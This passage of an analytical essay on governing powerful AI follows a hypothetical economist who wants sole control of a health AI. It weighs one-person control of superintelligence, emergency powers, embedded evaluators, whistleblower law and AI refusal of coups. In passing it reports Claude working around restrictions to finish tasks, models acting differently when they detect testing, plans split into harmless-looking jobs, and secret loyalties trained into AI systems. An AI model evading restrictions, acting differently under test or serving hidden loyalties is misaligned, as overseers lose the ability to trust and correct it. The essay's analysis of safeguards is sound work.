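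The third way is to defer while still disagreeing. She might follow the law, hold a vote, or do what she thinks a majority would choose. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to it until a conference the following February, where they settled on guidelines.

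The principle leads to a worse outcome when the lone dissenter is right. In the table, each of ten people has a 10% chance of mistaking the harmful act for good, and only a 30% chance of recognising the good but unpopular act as good.

| Who can decide | Chance that the harmful act happens | Chance that the good act happens |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten, acting alone | 65% | 97% |
| One of them, chosen in advance | 10% | 30% |
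| A majority of at least six | 0.01% | 5% |

The majority almost never does the harmful thing, but it usually also fails to do the good one. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among his colleagues, he would have kept quiet. They suggest that he could have imagined a wider vote that included members of the public. The same reasoning would give the economist's patients and neighbours a say, as well as the few people who can operate the AI.

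They also concede that much of history's progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Their answer is that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful correction. We can't tell from this whether AI companies today defer too much or too little, but a successful start-up founder is unlikely to defer too much.

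Ellsberg's case supports the economist less than it might seem to. He gave people information so they could judge the war for themselves, whereas she is keeping a decision from others because she expects them to get it wrong. If she thinks the majority is mistaken about her rival, she can do as Ellsberg did and publish her evidence.

The argument has two limits. First, the majority does so well only because the ten people make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same AI and it misleads them, they will probably all be wrong. Second, a single decision-maker also removes the curse, provided that she is the only one who can act. Bostrom and colleagues note that even letting the tallest person decide would work, though the group would then be stuck with that person's biases. Someone who wants to put one person in charge of AI can therefore accept the whole argument, since it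 is an argument against appointing yourself.

### The case for a single controller

Most people who defend sole control do so because they fear the alternatives. One writer set out an unusually full version of the argument in a 2026 debate with a friend. He imagines a superintelligent AI that reliably obeys one person, giving that person more power than any ruler in history. He thinks that person would probably use it well, and he estimates a 90–99% chance of a good or very good future.

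He argues that secure power "purifies", and that past rulers behaved badly largely because they had to fight for power and could lose it, along with their lives and their families. They therefore crushed anyone who threatened them. They also needed their subjects' land and labour, and their advisers lied to them. In the Soviet Union, for example, a regional party chief promised to triple his region's meat production and did such damage to its herds that output collapsed. A person with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone rich at almost no cost, and an honest AI would tell them when they were wrong. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, so the average person would become kinder over decades of safety and reflection.

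He then argues that if many people controlled such AIs, each AI could invent new weapons or build a still better AI, and whoever struck first might win. To survive, the rest of the world would need a defence against every new kind of attack. The only sure way to prevent the attacks would be to watch everyone all the time, and whoever watched would have the concentrated power that people had wanted to avoid.

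His opponent draws the opposite lesson from history. Leopold II of Belgium treated the Belgians fairly well and the Congolese horribly in the same years. Since the same man ruled both, the opponent thinks the difference was that the Congolese had no power over him. A ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't need anybody's labour, but that might leave people worse off, as it did when settlers who didn't need the Native Americans' labour took their land. The ruler might mean well and still force a religion or an ideology on everyone. Rulers also like agreeable advisers, so they would probably choose an AI that flattered them. The opponent also doubts that widely shared AI would be so dangerous, because other people's AIs would keep improving the defences, for example by designing a cure for a virus that one person's AI had designed.

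The opponent is more convincing about rulers than about weapons. Vaccinating a population takes longer than infecting it, and a defence that works against most new weapons may not be enough. But the defender's picture of human nature is largely conjecture, as he admits. No one has ever had the kind of power he describes, so neither historians nor psychologists can test its effects. Someone who can have anything without effort might spend a century improving themselves or being admired.

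The person in control would also be more likely than average to be malevolent. The defender guesses that fewer than 1% of people are thoroughly malevolent, but he accepts that they are more common in powerful positions. If one person in a hundred is malevolent, and such people are ten times as likely as others to win control, the chance of a malevolent ruler is about 9%. The defender himself puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome between 1% and 10%. With eight billion people at stake and no second chance, even 1% is far too high if there is any better option.

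Others compare a single dominant AI project to Tolkien's ring, as Altman did when he described the urge to be the one who controls AGI. On one version of the comparison, power corrupts because it frees people from the pressures that normally keep them decent. Most of us behave reasonably well partly because we depend on other people and have to care what they think, and a person whom nobody can refuse would not have to. This is nearly the reverse of the defender's theory, which treats dependence on others mainly as a source of fear. Both could be true, since a ruler might become both less frightened and less considerate.

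The comparison also raises a moral objection that applies however the ruler behaves. A project that gathers enough power to take over the world disempowers everybody else, even if they like the result. The objector is deliberately arguing one side, and he accepts that a single project might be the least bad option. He would trust the people who chose it more if they admitted that what they were doing was in some way wrong, much as Walzer wanted politicians with dirty hands to feel guilty.

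Some people think this debate overlooks an earlier problem. Before a superintelligence could serve one person, its makers would have to get it to do what he meant and not merely what he said. If he told it to make Mars habitable as fast as possible, it might use up the Earth for materials. If he gave the order drunk, it would have to decide whether he really wanted it. They think someone who seizes control of a superintelligence is much more likely to die along with everyone else than to rule.

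Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, rejects the idea that the good guys must win and take charge. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he writes that "no one entity should be in charge", including the AI. He points out that the United States has relied on checks and balances rather than on having saints or geniuses as presidents. He agrees that AI will become far more intelligent than we are, but denies that this determines who governs. He accepts that the dangers are real, but in his short essay he doesn't explain how to stop a small group with a very powerful AI from building a weapon.

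The two debaters agree about a good deal. Both would rather that nobody built superintelligence yet, or that it followed human values in general instead of one person's orders. The defender recommends sole control only as the less dangerous of two bad options. He also thinks a small, cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, and that the group should ideally answer to the public.

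That last concession matters because it separates the number of powerful AIs from the number of people who control each one. His argument about weapons is a reason to have few AIs, but not a reason for one person to control an AI alone. If the minister lets a second person stop the health AI, he doesn't create a rival AI or start an arms race.

The economist couldn't use the defender's argument anyway, because she is in the kind of situation where the defender says power makes people worse. She can lose her job, she has a rival, and she is afraid of what will happen if he wins.

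### Emergencies

In a real emergency, there may be no time to consult anyone. Suppose the economist discovers at midnight that the AI is about to cut the oxygen supply to forty hospitals, and only she can reach the controls. She should obviously stop it, and neither Estlund nor Pettit gives a reason to think otherwise. But like a passenger who grabs the wheel when the driver faints, she isn't entitled to keep control once the emergency is over.

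Longer emergencies are harder. Suppose an epidemic lasts three months, and the economist would save 300 more lives a month if she could approve the AI's plans without the committee. That makes 900 lives. But if there is a chance, c, that she never gives the power back, and permanent sole control would cost an expected 10,000 lives, the arrangement is worthwhile only if

900 > 10,000c, so c < 9%.

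A government could reasonably go ahead if it had a firm way of ending the arrangement, but it probably shouldn't if it relied on the economist to end it, because self-appointed guides have often kept control on the grounds that the danger wasn't over.

The Romans, who gave Pettit his idea of domination, also had an office for emergencies. A consul, one of the two chief magistrates, named a dictator to deal with a particular crisis, normally for no more than six months. The person who declared the emergency didn't gain the power, and the dictator needed fresh authority to stay on. For centuries dictators laid down their power, often early. But the arrangement depended on people continuing to respect it, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar, who had an army, became dictator for life.

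An AI makes it harder to know when an emergency has ended. The economist learns about infections and shortages through the system she controls, so the minister may have no independent way to check whether the danger has passed. Barak warns that governments have often used threats, some of them real, to take away people's freedoms. He says there were many actual Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, but in hindsight the loss of freedom wasn't worth it.

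So a genuine emergency can justify temporary sole control, but the person who has it shouldn't decide when it ends. It should end on a fixed date unless somebody else, with their own sources of information and nothing to gain, decides to renew it. If that other person can't tell whether the danger is over, they should let it lapse, since the government can grant the power again but may not be able to take it back. The economist's permission has already expired. She should give the minister the codes and tell him, as publicly as she can, why he shouldn't give them to her rival.

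## Which safeguards make collaboration easier to justify?

Suppose the economist hands over the codes. The minister switches the AI off for the time being instead of giving the codes to her rival, then asks her to come back and name her terms. She no longer trusts herself to notice when she has too much power, so she wants limits on her own conduct, on the government and company she works with, and on the AI. For each limit, she has to ask which objection it answers and who could remove it.

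### Promises made in advance

Before a collaborator has reasons to stay, she can write down what would make her leave. These exit conditions answer the objection that she will accept one small increase in danger after another. Todd recommends them, and Carlsmith had some of his own when he took his job.

The economist might promise to resign if the risk of catastrophe passes 1.5%. With the reserve of medicines in place, the plan would cause more deaths than it prevented at a risk of about 2%, so the limit leaves room for error. If the risk started at 1% and the minister kept adding tasks that each raised it by 0.3 points, the economist would have to resign after the second. But she estimates the risk herself, and she might lower her estimate to 1.4% to avoid resigning. A condition works better if other people can check it, such as a promise to leave if the minister restarts the AI after an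 inspector has stopped it. Publishing the promise makes it embarrassing to break, but that isn't always enough. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause even though it had published it.

She also has to be able to afford to leave. Her university could keep her old job open, and she could refuse any bonus that depends on the project's success. A fixed term also helps, because it removes her even if she never notices anything wrong. But somebody has to enforce it, since everyone forgot the end date on her permission to approve plans by herself.

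Freedom to speak is hard to secure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the safety researcher Tomek Korbak, who wrote before OpenAI dismissed him that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Even if his opinions had nothing to do with his dismissal, as OpenAI maintains, someone who is allowed to voice a worry may still not be allowed to share the evidence for it, and an adviser who can't say why she is worried will persuade few people. The economist should name two critics in her contract, perhaps a doctor who opposes the plan and an outside safety researcher, and get permission to show them the test reports every month. Without that permission, the ministry could later call those conversations leaks.

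The evidence for these personal safeguards is mostly anecdotal. Kokotajlo was willing to lose a fortune to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, but few people are like him. Nobody seems to have followed a group of AI workers to see whether those who wrote down exit conditions left when those conditions were met.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Promises by employees don't help the public much if the public has to take a company's word about the danger. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

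Outside testers had usually examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it. The danger also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.

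Anthropic acted first. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions about risks and incidents, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

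OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company, but OpenAI decides which employees the team may approach. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, adds that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

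This restriction matters most to an employee with bad news, since she would have to identify herself to her employer before an evaluator could hear the details. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But under the terms Zvi quotes, Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers can at least learn that something is missing.

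Evaluators need time as well as access. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff members and a third researcher had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of the three said was often wrong or overconfident. They still gave the public a detailed outside account of the incident, the best evidence so far that such inspections are worth having.

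The companies also choose their own evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But an evaluator without shares may still have a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if decision-makers give the findings little weight. Suppose inspectors in the health project could find and fix enough faults to cut the risk from 1% to 0.4%. If the minister ignored half their warnings, the risk would fall only to about 0.7%. If their presence also reassured him enough to give the AI wider powers, and this added 0.4 percentage points, the risk would be 1.1%, slightly higher than without inspectors.

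### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls and set up a team to check that the controls work. An outside auditor and a board committee are to provide further checks.

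On 3 December, with most of the work still to be done, the companies met officials to set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them.

| Commitment | Done by early December 2026 | Still missing or to come |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | METR has had a team inside since October | Similar access for other evaluators |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Agreements with four groups in November | The employee-like access that Altman promised |
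| White House accord | Companies and officials have agreed dates | Internal team and outside auditor by 31 December; board review and minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |

A company that misses one of these dates will break a promise but not a law. The accord therefore only slightly addresses the complaint that companies judge their own work, and it does nothing for people who say they never accepted the risk.

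### The power to stop

None of the reported arrangements lets an evaluator halt a training run or block a release. Evaluators can publish their findings and hope that the company, its customers or a government will act. The economist can ask for a stronger safeguard, because a government can give an inspector real authority over its own hospitals.

She should want it to be harder to approve the AI's plans than to stop the AI. If two people must approve each plan and either can stop the AI, neither has sole control, and a surgeon who annoys one of them has less to fear. But people will sometimes stop it by mistake. With the reserve, the plan prevents about 38 deaths a week, while a catastrophe would cause 850,000. Stopping the AI for a week is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance that it prevents a catastrophe. Four mistaken week-long stops a year, for nine years, would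 lead to nearly 1,400 deaths. To make up for those deaths, the power to stop the AI would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.16 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, a reduction of that size seems plausible, though nobody could measure it.

This assumes that the hospitals can manage for a week without the AI. If the administrators who used to order the medicines have all left, switching it off might cause the collapse it was supposed to prevent. The government would have to keep enough of these administrators employed and in practice, and a finance minister will eventually question paying staff to do work that the AI does better.

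### People who report danger

Inspectors can't act on a danger if everyone who knows about it is afraid to report it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees who report a grave danger to the public. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

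That list doesn't include conversations with outside groups such as METR, though a safety researcher may find those the most natural to have. The act is less than a year old, so there is little evidence of how well it protects anyone. Even an employee who wins her case after two years in court may be unable to get another job in the industry.

Companies also have their own rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers illegal conduct and intentional breaches of the company's safety policies, and lists retaliation as a form of misconduct. Employees can also use it to report other kinds of misconduct. But a dangerous project may break no law or company policy, in which case an employee worried about it has no misconduct to report. The economist's staff would need protection for reporting a danger they honestly believe exists, even if no one has broken a rule.

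### An AI that refuses

The economist's AI could already replace many of the officials whose support a ruler needs. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, extends this worry to automated police and states funded by data centres instead of people's work. People might keep voting after losing most of their power.

One safeguard is to make the AI refuse to help people seize power illegitimately. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, which Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write, observe that such people used to need many hands, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies. They want Claude to regard itself as one of those hands and to refuse "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes their comparison of Claude to a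 soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

Claude is meant to judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by considering how the person is gaining it, whether anyone can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These questions would show that a general's request for help in closing parliament was illegitimate. The economist's request might have seemed legitimate, because she wanted only three more months of a permission she already had, and the security service had a good reason to restrict the test reports. An AI that treated every such request as a coup would be useless in a hospital. A simpler safeguard would be for the AI to stop accepting her approvals on the day her permission expired.

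Refusing to help gives an AI fairly modest power, since people can still do the work themselves. Anthropic asks Claude to object openly when it won't help, and not to hand over deliberately poor work while pretending to do its best. This openness makes a mistaken refusal easier to correct.

Nobody has shown that this would work against a serious attempt to take power. A model may refuse in a test because it detects that it is being tested. The incidents of 2026 are also discouraging, since Claude sometimes worked around restrictions just to finish a routine task. A conspirator could also divide a plan into hundreds of harmless-looking jobs, as people have long done with human subordinates.

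### Who can change the rule?

Even if Claude follows the rule perfectly, Anthropic wrote it and can rewrite it. Lawfare objects to the word "constitution" because a political constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, and Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do that. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* likewise calls the document an alignment tool in practice, not something that binds the company or makes it legally liable.

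Anthropic says that its more detailed guidelines must never conflict with the constitution, and that if they do, it will work to update the constitution. That keeps the rules consistent, but a company could also make them consistent by weakening the constitution. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. He is probably right, since a mistake that nobody could correct might be worse than a rule that its owner can change. But the rule against seizing power is meant to restrain the people at Anthropic, among others, so they shouldn't be able to remove it quietly. An outside evaluator who can see how the company trains its models could check that it still trains them to follow the published rule.

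In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about AI systems that are loyal to whoever runs an institution, systems with secret loyalties trained into them, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems by a few people. They recommend that developers and governments forbid AI to assist in coups, inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and secure them against tampering. They also want several independent bodies to have access to powerful systems and know what they can do, so that a leader who misuses one will face people with comparable tools. These safeguards together are more robust than the AI's refusal alone, because a conspirator would have to defeat several at once. But a government facing a real enemy will find reasons not to share its best system.

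OpenAI made a broader promise in April 2026. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says that the company will resist the concentration of power in a few hands, and that AI labs shouldn't make the key decisions about AI alone. He also reserves the right to change the principles, but promises to be open about when, how and why. He expects, for instance, that OpenAI may sometimes have to give users less freedom in order to protect society. The public would learn of a change but could not prevent it. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written limits that nobody has the power to enforce, and OpenAI's principles are a good example.

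### The economist's terms

The economist can now answer the minister. She will take the post again on these terms:

1. The neighbouring country's parliament agrees to the plan before the AI goes back to work, and the government keeps the reserve of medicines.
2. She serves for two years. Her own parliament may renew the appointment once, after a public hearing. Her codes stop working on the last day, whether or not anyone remembers.
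3. A second official, whom parliament chooses, must also approve every plan.
4. She, the second official and the chief inspector can each stop the AI alone, and it takes two of them to restart it. The hospitals practise working without it every three months.
5. Inspectors see every test report, speak to staff in private, and publish without permission from the minister or the company. The neighbours appoint one of them.
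6. The AI takes on no new task until the inspectors have tested it and compared the total risk with the original 1%. The company announces any change to the AI's rules, and the inspectors test that too.
7. Staff may report a danger to the inspectors or to either parliament. The ministry can't dismiss anyone who has done so without the consent of an independent tribunal.
8. She may speak publicly about the risks and show the test reports to her two named critics.
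9. She resigns and explains why if the inspectors put the risk above 1.5%, or if the minister breaks any of these terms.

These terms would have prevented most of what went wrong the first time. They also give the neighbours a say, and the lack of one was the most serious objection to the plan. But a vote in parliament doesn't mean that all 20 million people consent, and a neighbour whose party lost the vote will bear the same risk as everyone else. Someone who believes that nobody may endanger her without her agreement will still object. Patients at home who would prefer longer waiting lists to a powerful AI may object too.

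Even if the safeguards halved the risk to 0.5%, the expected death toll would still be 4,250, and the economist can't prove they would halve it. If a catastrophe happened, she would share responsibility for it, perhaps more than she would have without the safeguards, because she designed the protections that failed. If she has spent her life campaigning against medical risks that people haven't chosen, she may still be betraying that work.

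Her contract covers only one country's hospitals. The company can spend the government's fees on building a more dangerous model, and other governments may adopt the health plan without requiring inspectors. She could ask the company to accept outside evaluators for its next model too, but one customer may not have enough influence to get that.

The minister may refuse her terms, because her rival would take the job without them. She could compromise on some points, for example by accepting a three-year term or fewer drills. But she shouldn't give up the neighbours' agreement, the second official, or the inspector's power to stop the AI. Without those, the neighbours would again bear a risk they had never accepted, and the inspectors could only publish warnings that the minister was free to ignore.
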